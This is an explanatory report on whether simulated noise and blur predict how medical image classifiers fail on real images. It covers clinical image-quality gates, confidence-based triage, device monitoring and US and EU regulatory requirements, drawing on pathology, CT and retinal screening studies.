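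### A benchmark checked against real test images

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind the retinal classifiers, tested whether networks that make more errors on simulated faults also make more errors on new, real images. Their paper, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, applied nine corruptions to pathology images, each at five severity levels: JPEG compression, pixelation, defocus blur, motion blur, pen marks, air bubbles, and changes in brightness, saturation and hue. None of these is noise, so the study can support using simulated blur to predict failure on real images, but not simulated noise.

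They trained ten convolutional networks on both datasets and three vision transformers on LocalTCT only, because the transformers trained unstably on PatchCamelyon's small images.

| | PatchCamelyon | LocalTCT |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Lymph node tissue, 96 pixels wide | Cervical cells, 224 pixels wide |
| Classes | 2 (cancer spread or none) | 6 |
| Error on clean images | 9.7–14.9% | 12.6–16.1% |
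| Error on corrupted images | 23.2–28.8% | 26.4–32.9% |
| Corrupted error ÷ clean error | 1.8–2.8 | 1.9–2.4 |
| Corrupted images that experts found plausible | 127 of 135 | 130 of 135 |
| Corrupted images that experts read correctly | 118 of 135 | 127 of 135 |

Accuracy on clean images poorly predicted accuracy on corrupted ones. MobileNetV2 had the lowest error of the ten networks on clean PatchCamelyon images but ranked eighth on the corrupted ones. AlexNet had the lowest ratio of corrupted to clean error on both datasets, mainly because it made the most errors on clean images. Defocus was one of the harder corruptions. On one dataset, most networks misclassified more than 30% of the defocused images but fewer than 20% of those with pen marks.

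The expert ratings suggest that most of the corrupted images could still be diagnosed, so much of the networks' extra error probably came from poor robustness. But the experts saw only three original images per dataset, each in 45 corrupted versions. They also judged only whether each fault could occur, not how often.

More importantly, Zhang and colleagues checked how the trained networks' errors on validation images, either clean or corrupted, correlated with their errors on a separate set of real test images. The LocalTCT test images came from more than six hospitals that had supplied no training or validation images.

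| Error compared with real test error | PatchCamelyon | LocalTCT |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean validation images | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Error on corrupted validation images | 0.51 | 0.45 |

(The second pair of figures is for PatchCamelyon according to the paper's introduction, but for LocalTCT according to its results section.) If the figures are taken at face value, validation error on clean images was useless for choosing the network that would do best in new hospitals, while error on corrupted images was moderately useful.

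Each correlation comes from 30 points. If those points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.11 to 0.70 for the correlation of 0.45 and −0.38 to 0.34 for the correlation of −0.02. For PatchCamelyon, the two intervals would be 0.18 to 0.74 and 0.01 to 0.64, which overlap so much that they are little evidence of a difference. But the points probably aren't independent, because they seem to come from ten convolutional networks trained three times each, and copies of the same network tend to perform similarly. With ten independent points, the interval around 0.45 would be −0.25 to 0.84, so there might be no relationship.

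Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so the test images also differed from the training images in more than focus. Three of the nine corruptions change brightness or colour, and those three may account for much of the correlation. The result somewhat supports testing on a mixture of corruptions when choosing between models, but it doesn't show that failure on simulated defocus predicts failure on real defocus.

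Evidence from outside medicine is mixed. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites work in which robustness to synthetic blur strongly predicted robustness to real blur, and experiments in which the usual synthetic corruptions didn't predict robustness to natural ones. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a very strong correlation between average performance on synthetic corruptions and performance on ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The correlation was even stronger for performance on the worst corruption.

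### What simulated faults leave out

A real camera blurs the light first, then adds noise, and often compresses the image. Software that blurs a finished image adds the blur last, so it smooths away the grain and compression marks that a real blurred image would have.

Kohlberger, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-Slide Image Focus Quality*, trained networks to grade how far out of focus a patch of a pathology slide is, using sharp patches that they had blurred in software. They then tested the networks on about 37,700 real patches that a pathologist had graded. The table shows the rank correlation between the networks' grades and the pathologist's on two scanners, where 1 means both put the patches in the same order.

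| Training images | Leica scanner | Hamamatsu scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur only | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| Gaussian blur, then shot noise | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| Gaussian blur, then shot noise and JPEG compression | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Disc-shaped blur, then shot noise and JPEG compression | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Networks trained on blur alone graded almost all the out-of-focus patches as sharp. They had probably learned that grain and compression marks occur only in sharp images. Replacing the Gaussian blur kernel with a disc-shaped one hardly changed the ranking, but it corrected a tendency to underrate strong blur.

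A focus grader is an extreme case because its task depends on what blur looks like. A cancer classifier may be less affected by compression marks. Careful simulation can also work well. Yang and colleagues trained a focus grader on only 384 sharp microscope images, which they blurred with a physical model of the optics before adding shot noise. On real images, its grade was within one level of the correct one, on an 11-level scale, 95% of the time.

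Most benchmarks also blur the whole image equally. In *DeepFocus*, Senaras, Niazi and colleagues (2018) scanned slides at nine focus settings and trained a network to detect blurred tiles. The network recognised 93% of the tiles as blurred when the focus was 1.5 µm off in one direction, but only 70% when it was equally far off in the other. On one slide, the second figure was 17%. They explain that the tissue is about 5 µm thick, so some nuclei stayed sharp while others blurred. A standard defocus kernel can't reproduce this, because it blurs every nucleus equally. The same problem arises in retinal photographs, where the loss of sharpness can be local or global (*DR|GRADUATE*, 2019).

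Real faults also occur together. *RFormer* (2022), which collected 120 pairs of poor and good photographs of the same eyes, found uneven lighting and other artefacts alongside the blur. *Acquire Precise and Comparable Fundus Image Quality Score* (2024) also lists haze and darkness as common. Faults that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination, which a benchmark that adds one fault at a time would miss. In the cracked row of pixels from the first section, blur cut the crack's contrast from 60 grey levels to 30. Noise with σ = 20 leaves the sharp crack three standard deviations darker than the bone, but the blurred crack only one and a half.

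The main reason to doubt simulated noise is that it is usually independent from pixel to pixel, while real CT noise is not. *Generative Models Improve Radiomics Reproducibility in Low Dose CTs* (2021) compared simulated noise with noise from real scans of a test object. The intensities were fairly similar (19.4 and 17.1 decibels), but the average power spectral density, which describes how noise is spread over coarse and fine detail, was about 13 times as high in the real scans.

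### Faults added after shrinking

Benchmarks such as MedMNIST-C add faults after shrinking the images, so they don't measure how much shrinking weakens a real fault. In the earlier fundus camera example, shrinking a photograph about ninefold by averaging cut independent noise about ninefold and reduced a five-pixel blur to about half a pixel. The clinical photographs in *Acquire Precise and Comparable Fundus Image Quality Score* are 2,304 × 1,728 pixels, so they need about as much shrinking for a network that takes 224-pixel images.

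Even half a pixel overstates the effect of the blur, because averaging spreads each point over nine original pixels even when the image is in focus. That spread has a variance of 9²/12 = 6.75 along one direction, and the disc adds 2.5²/4 = 1.56, so the total width grows by only 11%.

Correlated noise survives shrinking better than independent noise. If it forms blotches three pixels wide, each averaged 9 × 9 block contains about nine separate blotches, so the noise falls only about threefold, for example from 18 grey levels to 6. Independent noise would fall to 2. Adding independent noise to an already small image therefore exaggerates the harm from fine sensor grain much more than the harm from coarse CT noise or speckle. This fits the tiny losses that Erenstein and colleagues found when they added noise to chest X-rays before shrinking them.

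Shrinking matters less in pathology, where software often analyses small patches at full resolution and a five-pixel blur stays five pixels wide.

### Slides with real focus errors

Kohlberger and colleagues ran LYNA, a breast cancer detector, on 128 lymph node slides and compared its AUC on patches with different amounts of real blur. They then added disc-shaped blur to all the patches in software and repeated the test. The AUC fell gradually as blur increased in both cases, which is fairly direct evidence that simulated defocus changes performance in the same direction as real defocus.

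The sizes of the two losses are harder to compare. Few patches were badly out of focus, so the researchers had to merge the real blur into five broad groups. The sharp and blurred patches also showed different tissue. Fat, for instance, is harder to focus on than a tumour and looks different. Finally, the blur grades came from the researchers' own focus grader, which was trained on simulated blur.

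On one of their slides, the scanner had left a whole strip of tissue out of focus, and LYNA wrongly marked the strip as free of tumour. In the prostate study, the errors caused by simulated blur were also mostly missed tumours.

In *Z-Stack Scanning can Improve AI Detection of Mitosis*, Gu, Onstott and colleagues (2025) scanned the same 22 slides of meningioma, a brain tumour, at one focal depth and again at five. They did this on three scanners and used three AI systems to look for dividing cells, which are about 10 µm across. Average sensitivity rose from 0.601 with one depth to 0.704 with five, and it rose in all nine combinations of scanner and system. This gain amounts to finding roughly 600 more of the 5,939 dividing cells on the 21 test slides. Precision hardly changed (0.753 and 0.757).

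The single-depth scans had no serious focus problems, so a slide-wide blur score might have passed them all. But some of the ten-point gain may have other causes. The software made 20 predictions per candidate cell instead of 4, and more predictions can help even without better focus. The experts had also marked the dividing cells on scans with five depths, so the reference may include cells that were barely visible at a single depth. The study therefore shows that slight, local defocus can matter for small targets, but it doesn't isolate the loss caused by defocus, so its result can't be compared directly with a benchmark's.

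### CT scans at real low doses

Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, combined simulation with real scans. They started with 50 pairs of chest CT scans, each with a full-dose version and a simulated version at 10% of the dose. Subtracting one from the other gave an image of the noise alone, with its blotchy texture intact. To simulate another dose D, they multiplied this noise image by

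a = √[(1/D − 1) ÷ (1/0.1 − 1)]

and added it to the full-dose scan. For 3% of the dose, about that of a chest X-ray, a is 1.9.

Software then outlined organs and took measurements to flag six conditions, including fatty liver and emphysema. At 3% of the full dose, its results matched the full-dose results for fatty liver in 88% of patients. At 25%, about the dose used for lung cancer screening, they matched for emphysema in only 58%. Because each pair of images lined up exactly, the researchers could measure the full-dose image using outlines from the low-dose one, and vice versa. For these two conditions, the mismatches came from shifts in measured tissue density at low doses, not from the outlines. Correcting for the average shift raised agreement to 96% for fatty liver and 92% for emphysema. For osteoporosis, the main problem at very low doses was that the software failed to outline the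 vertebra.

Li and colleagues also had real scans of 22 people at the screening dose and at about a tenth of it. Measurements at the two doses correlated strongly, except for calcium in the heart's arteries, and differed by a consistent offset, much as in the simulation. But the lower-dose scans also used a different tube voltage and a tin filter, which can shift densities regardless of dose. Li and colleagues warn that their simulation probably underestimates electronic noise at the lowest doses, so real scans at those doses could be worse.

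Other real scans suggest that moderate dose cuts do little harm. In *Prospective evaluation of deep learning image reconstruction for Lung-RADS*, 40 patients had scans at 0.96 and 0.12 milligray. The eightfold lower dose should raise the relative noise about 2.8 times. Software found 72.1% of lung nodules at the higher dose and 67.4% at the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

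Researchers can scan a phantom, a model of the human body, at any dose, and they know exactly where its nodules are. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading*, placed 169 artificial nodules in a chest phantom and tested four commercial detectors. The detectors performed about as well at 1.76 milligray as at 5.71. At 0.15 milligray, three lost 7 to 11 percentage points of sensitivity, while the fourth, which was much less sensitive overall, didn't decline.

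Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, found a much larger effect that depended on how the scanner's software reconstructed the image. The table shows the share of nodules that a commercial detector found, counting only nodules of the sizes it is designed to detect.

| Reconstruction method | Found at 5.1 milligray | Found at 0.1 milligray |
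|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 84.5% | 0% |
| Hybrid iterative | 83.3% | 71.4% |
| Model-based iterative | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Deep learning | 84.5% | 75.0% |

All four images in each column came from the same X-ray measurements, so dose alone is a poor predictor of how well the detector will do. Two radiologists still found 62.5% of all the nodules in the low-dose images from filtered back projection, although they knew where to look. In one example, the noise was so strong that the detector no longer recognised the lung. A benchmark that adds noise to a finished image leaves out reconstruction entirely. Depending on the noise added, it could predict the collapse in the first row or the mild loss in the last, but it couldn't show that the same dose can lead to either.

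### Retaken photographs of the retina

In *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2021) took 5,176 retinal photographs of 1,294 people over 65. Their software classified 1,487 of the photographs (28.7%) as poor quality, and staff retook each of these once. The table compares the AUC of the software's grading on the poor-quality photographs and on the retakes.

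| Grade of retinopathy | AUC, first photograph | AUC, retake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.780 | 0.912 | 0.132 |
| Mild | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.053 |
| Moderate | 0.921 | 0.946 | 0.025 |
| Severe | 0.936 | 0.947 | 0.011 |
| Proliferative (most advanced) | 0.934 | 0.942 | 0.008 |

Poor image quality harmed performance most when the software had to tell healthy eyes from diseased ones or recognise mild disease, whose only sign is microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels). It barely affected recognition of the two most advanced grades. This fits the simulated tests, where classifiers that depended on small details tended to lose the most accuracy.

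The gains include the effects of more than blur, because the software also rejected photographs for artefacts and bad framing. They probably understate the effect of poor quality, since 422 of the retakes were still poor. Sensitivity fell for some grades, including moderate disease, where it went from 91.6% to 79.1% while specificity rose from 75.9% to 90.9%. Dai and colleagues chose each threshold to balance sensitivity and specificity, so a different threshold for the retakes may explain these changes.

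### The case for simulation

Zhang and colleagues accept that their corruptions are "not equivalent to real-world ones" but argue that performance on them still reflects how well a model adapts. Di Salvo and colleagues emphasise that their corrupted test sets are reproducible, so any team can test a new model on the same images.

In nearly all the studies of real faults, something else changed along with the noise or blur, such as the tissue, the tube voltage, the framing or the number of predictions. Simulation can change one thing at a time, which is how Li and colleagues separated shifted densities from failed outlines. Simulation is therefore often better than real data for finding out why a model fails, or for comparing two models on the same fault.

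Simulated tests can be repeated exactly, but they are much weaker at predicting failure on real clinical images. Repeatability doesn't make the blur more realistic, and how much accuracy a classifier loses in a clinic also depends on how often each fault occurs, which severity levels don't specify. A developer can narrow the gap between simulated and real results by adding faults to full-size images in the order the equipment produces them, then checking the results against a modest number of real poor-quality images.

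Simulated and real blur are easiest to compare in pathology, because a glass slide stays the same between scans and extra scans harm nobody. Kohlberger and colleagues scanned one lymph node slide at 21 focal depths, but they used the scans to test their focus grader, not the cancer detector. Running a detector on many slides scanned this way, and on sharp scans of the same tissue blurred in software to the same degree, would show how closely simulated losses in accuracy match real ones.

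## What can a clinic do about noisy or blurred images?

A clinic can check the quality of each image before its diagnostic classifier sees it. A separate model scores the image, and if the score is too low, the software rejects the image, asks for a retake or sends it to a person. This check is most useful while the patient is still in the room. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance* notes that X-ray staff typically find poor images only when they look through them after the exam, and then have to repeat the exposure.

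### How software detects blur

Older focus detectors use a formula. A common one, the Tenengrad, adds up the squared changes in brightness across an image, which are larger at sharp edges than at blurred ones. A simple version adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and gives these scores for the row of bone pixels from the first section.

| Row of pixels | Sharpness score |
|---|---|
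| Sharp, with crack | 7,200 |
| Blurred (¼, ½, ¼), with crack | 900 |
| Noisy (σ = 10), with crack | 8,483 |
| Sharp, intact bone | 0 |

The formula detects the blur, but it rates the noisy row as sharper than the original. It also gives intact bone the lowest score, because a smooth surface has no edges. A fixed threshold on such a score would therefore pass some grainy images and reject some good ones.

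Neural networks can learn to tell smooth tissue from blurred tissue. For example, Senaras and colleagues trained DeepFocus, the 2018 detector from the previous section, on 16 pathology slides. An operator first focused the scanner by hand on each slide, and a tile of 64 × 64 pixels counted as "in focus" if it was scanned within 0.5 µm of that setting. DeepFocus averaged 93.2% accuracy on six new slides, compared with 69.4% for an older method based on hand-designed measures.

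That accuracy still produces many false alarms on a whole slide. A tile is about 16 µm wide, so a square centimetre of tissue contains about 400,000 of them. DeepFocus misclassified 3.1% of perfectly focused tiles as blurred, which would be about 12,500 tiles per square centimetre on a scan with no blur. A laboratory would need a further rule, such as rescanning only when many neighbouring tiles fail.

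In *Automated Disease Detection in Gastroscopy Videos Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 to filter blurred frames out of stomach video before the rest went to a disease classifier. The filter classified 94.7% of 229 test images correctly as blurred or clear. They then raised the threshold for calling a frame blurred from the usual 0.5 to 0.7, so that the filter removed only very blurred frames. Discarding a video frame loses little information, because another arrives a fraction of a second later. They don't report how the disease classifier performed without the filter, so the filter's benefit is unknown.

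Newer detectors of low-quality images can be very accurate, but their accuracy varies. *Image Quality as an Important Confounder in Quantitative OCT Angiography*, a review of scans that map the blood vessels of the retina, reports a network that recognised low-quality scans with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.82 for the signal strength that the machine displays. Among 4,555 images with an apparently adequate signal strength, about 21% were not good enough to analyse. *The German National Cohort* ran four image-quality models on 203,493 retinal photographs and checked them against five experts on 100 of these. The rank correlation with the experts' average grade was 0.89 for the best model and 0.54 for the worst, so a clinic should test a detector on its own images before relying on it.

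### Quality gates in real clinics

In the best-known field study, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand, where Google was testing software that screens for diabetic retinopathy. They describe a gap between the image quality the model required and what the clinics could achieve. According to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* in MIT Technology Review, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit the photographs, and they were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected image.

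The team then changed the process after a rejection so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable images alongside the patient's records, and only patients who needed a visit had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease in a trial at nine Thai sites from December 2018 to March 2020. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The published summary doesn't separate these reasons, so it doesn't show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph.

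The Thai image-quality check was strict, but others have let almost every image through. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), staff at ten Danish general practices photographed patients' eyes without pupil-widening drops. The software could mark an image as too poor to analyse but never did, although two human checkers judged 18.6% of the images ungradable. Staff had learned to check images themselves, but the camera showed each one for only two seconds, and some staff relied on the software's check.

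*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result at a health centre in Punjab. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and the software flagged only 4 of them. Twenty-one of the 50 eyes had cataracts, and the software flagged none of those. Another photograph probably wouldn't help an eye with a dense cataract, so a good gate should refer the patient to a doctor instead of prompting repeated retakes.

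A quality check built into the camera did much better in *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care* (Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues, 2025), a study by the camera's manufacturer, Verily. The camera takes up to 30 images in a fifth of a second and merges them into one. Its software then estimates how much of the retina is visible without darkness, glare, blur or haze, and prompts a retake if the score is below a fixed cut-off. Three ophthalmologists judged 21 of 343 images ungradable by majority vote, and the camera had flagged 20 of these. It also flagged 30 images that the doctors could read, so three in five of its retake prompts were unnecessary. That rate is reasonable when a retake takes seconds, but it would be too high if each retake required another appointment.

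### What rejection costs for 1,000 patients

Krogh and colleagues published their results with and without the ungradable images, so we can estimate how a gate as strict as their human checkers would have performed. The table scales the figures from 183 patients to 1,000. Each image shows one eye.

| | In the study | Per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 336 | 1,836 |
| Images rejected | 62 | 339 |
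| Patients with no image left | 20 | 109 |
| Patients with at least one image rejected | 42–62 | 230–339 |
| Missed disease avoided (eyes) | 2 | 11 |
| False alarms avoided (eyes) | 2 | 11 |
| Correct results discarded (eyes) | 58 | 317 |

The gate would reject 339 images to avoid 22 errors. If only patients with no usable image had to return, 109 would return, about ten for each diseased eye that would otherwise be missed. If the clinic required a good image of both eyes, between 230 and 339 patients would have to return.

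Surprisingly, the software was wrong on a smaller share of the poor images (4 of 62) than of the good ones (32 of 274). This may be because it looks for small red spots in the retina, and blur hides both real lesions and harmless specks, so the software misses more disease but raises fewer false alarms. It missed two of the four diseased eyes in the poor images, compared with three of 15 in the good ones. These numbers are far too small to give a reliable rate, but they show why a gate shouldn't be judged by overall accuracy in screening, where most eyes are healthy.

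A clinic can instead retake poor photographs on the spot. In the Chinese retinal study in the previous section, one retake fixed 72% of the rejected photographs. At that rate, about 96 of the 339 images would still be poor, and at most about 31 patients would have no usable image. The Danish protocol has staff wait at least 20 seconds between photographs so that the pupil can recover from the flash. At 20 seconds each, 339 retakes would add just under two hours of waiting, which is much less of a burden than 109 extra visits.

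A clinic that sends patients away also relies on them to come back. Of 64 patients whom Duggal and colleagues referred to an eye doctor, only nine went, and the most common reason for not going was the harvest. If patients with rejected images returned at the same rate, only one or two of the 11 diseased eyes that the software would otherwise have missed would get a proper examination because of the gate. The gate would also have rejected images of 11 diseased eyes that the software had flagged correctly, so the clinic has to treat a rejection as an unfinished test, not a negative result.

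Patients are more likely to attend follow-up appointments when they get a result immediately. In a trial in Rwanda described in *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 51.5% of referred patients attended after an immediate AI-supported result, compared with 39.6% after delayed human grading. An American study in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found follow-up rates of 35.5% with AI and 12% without. A patient whose image fails the gate gets no immediate result, and so may be less likely to attend.

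Developers choose how strict a quality gate is, but the same setting may reject a different share of images in a new clinic. For the Indian study of a handheld Bosch camera, Bawankar and colleagues set the thresholds during training so that the software would call about 10–20% of images inconclusive, but it called only 3.9% inconclusive in the trial. They left inconclusive images out of the accuracy figures, as many studies do. Rejecting difficult cases can raise a product's measured accuracy, so a clinic comparing two products should ask what share of images each one rejects as well as how accurate it is on the rest.

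### Can the classifier's own confidence serve as the gate?

Most classifiers already output a probability, so a clinic could skip the separate quality model and send every low-confidence case to a doctor. This works only if confidence falls when an image is too poor to read.

Zhang and colleagues, whose pathology benchmark appeared in the previous section, tested this. They recorded the classifier's confidence in its answer for each image at six levels, from clean to the most severe corruption. Ideally, confidence falls at every step. Their metric counts the swaps of neighbouring values needed to sort the six confidences from highest to lowest, then divides by the number of pairs. For example, confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.60 need two swaps. Six values make 15 pairs, so the score is 2/15, or 13%. A random order would average 50%.

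The 13 networks scored between about 36% and 54%, so nearly half of the pairs seem to have been in the wrong order. The real share may be lower, because the printed formula divides by 10, the number of pairs among five values. If the software did the same, only 24–36% of the pairs were out of order. The metric also counts a tiny rise in confidence, such as from 0.990 to 0.991, as heavily as a large one, and a pen mark at the edge of an image may not justify any loss of confidence. The metric doesn't measure whether wrong answers come with lower confidence than right ones, which matters more for a gate.

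A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time. The expected calibration error groups a model's predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90% confident on a group of images and gets 70% right, that group's gap is 20 points.

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked three vision-language models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, to state their confidence when answering questions about everyday photographs. On easy questions, all three were overconfident at every strength of Gaussian noise and defocus blur, and their calibration got worse as noise increased but changed little with defocus. On harder questions, both noise and defocus made calibration worse. In one example, GPT-4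 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After a little noise was added, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. These models are several generations old and the photographs weren't medical, but Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models on medical images, with answers staying consistent while accuracy fell.

Abstention, where a model declines to answer, can help. GPT-4 Vision abstained more often than the other two models under defocus and was also the best calibrated. But all three models abstained about equally often under noise, and their calibration still differed, so abstaining more often doesn't fully explain GPT-4 Vision's better calibration.

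Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, tested a more elaborate measure of uncertainty on networks that outline tumours in simulated brain MRI scans. They ran the network 30 times on each slice, randomly switching off some of its internal features each time, and averaged the outputs. They treated a slice as doubtful if the averaged output was far from certain. Under moderate Gaussian noise, this score separated failed outlines from successful ones with an AUC of 0.843. Under defocus blur, the AUC was 0.109, so failed slices usually looked more certain than successful ones. Few slices failed under blur, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the method clearly didn't detect the failures.

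They also tried sending the most uncertain slices to a doctor. On clean scans, reviewing a quarter of the slices raised the average overlap with the correct outline on the remaining slices from 0.990 to 0.994. That is a lot of work for a very small gain. It might be worthwhile on noisy scans, but they don't report the same calculation for those.

Confidence is likely to be a poor gate for blur in particular, for two reasons. Blur can erase a small lesion and leave an image that looks healthy, as happened with the missed tumours in the prostate study. And if a network's output drifts towards the class frequencies in its training data, as Kang and colleagues observed, a screening model trained on 1% diseased images will drift towards a 1% probability of disease, which a confidence gate would accept as a very certain negative. Low confidence is still a good reason to ask a doctor, but the image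 may be inadequate even when confidence is high.

### Monitoring after installation

A gate checks one image at a time, so it can miss a camera that is slowly getting worse. A clinic can detect such changes by recording noise, sharpness and rejection rate separately for each device. Suppose a camera takes 200 photographs a week and the gate normally rejects 5% of them. The expected number of rejections is 10, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1. A count of 20 or more would rarely occur by chance, so it is worth investigating.

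The cause might be the patients rather than the camera. In the Danish study, people with ungradable images were on average about three years older than the whole group. A clinic can tell the two causes apart by scanning a phantom, which never changes. The spread of pixel values in a flat part of the phantom measures noise, and the width of a sharp edge measures blur. If the relative noise rises by about 41% at the same exposure settings, and shot noise dominates, the detector is probably recording half as much signal as before. Staff should take these measurements before any software smooths or rescales the image, which can hide the change. They can check a slide scanner the same way by rescanning a reference slide.

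Monitoring should also cover the people who take the images. In MDedge's coverage of an eye-screening programme at Temple University, a retina specialist said that photographers need continued monitoring as well as initial training to avoid ungradable images. In *Enhancing breast positioning quality through real-time AI feedback*, Sexauer, Riehle and colleagues (2025) scored breast positioning in mammograms before a hospital installed feedback software, just after, and again one and two years later. The study did not address noise or blur, but the same schedule would show whether an improvement in sharpness lasts.

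Duggal and colleagues measured how well the software and human graders agreed on image quality each month. Kappa, their measure of agreement, rose from 0 in February to 0.74 in June, which they attribute to the optometrist taking better photographs with experience. These kappa values are doubtful given their other figures. The software caught only 4 of 50 ungradable eyes and passed all the others, which should give an overall kappa of about 0.14, not the 0.69 they report. A clinic can check raw counts of caught and missed images more easily than a single agreement score.

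### What US and EU rules require

Regulators require manufacturers to consider image quality, but the main rules don't set a maximum level of noise or blur. In the United States, 21 CFR 886.1100 covers software that diagnoses retinal disease from images. The manufacturer must describe how the camera affects the software's performance and state the camera's minimum specifications. It must also test the software under the expected conditions of use, provide training in taking good images, and warn users about factors that reduce image quality.

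In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds more specific duties for high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. Article 13 requires their instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy. Under Article 26, a clinic that controls the input data must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. These duties were originally set to start in August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest.
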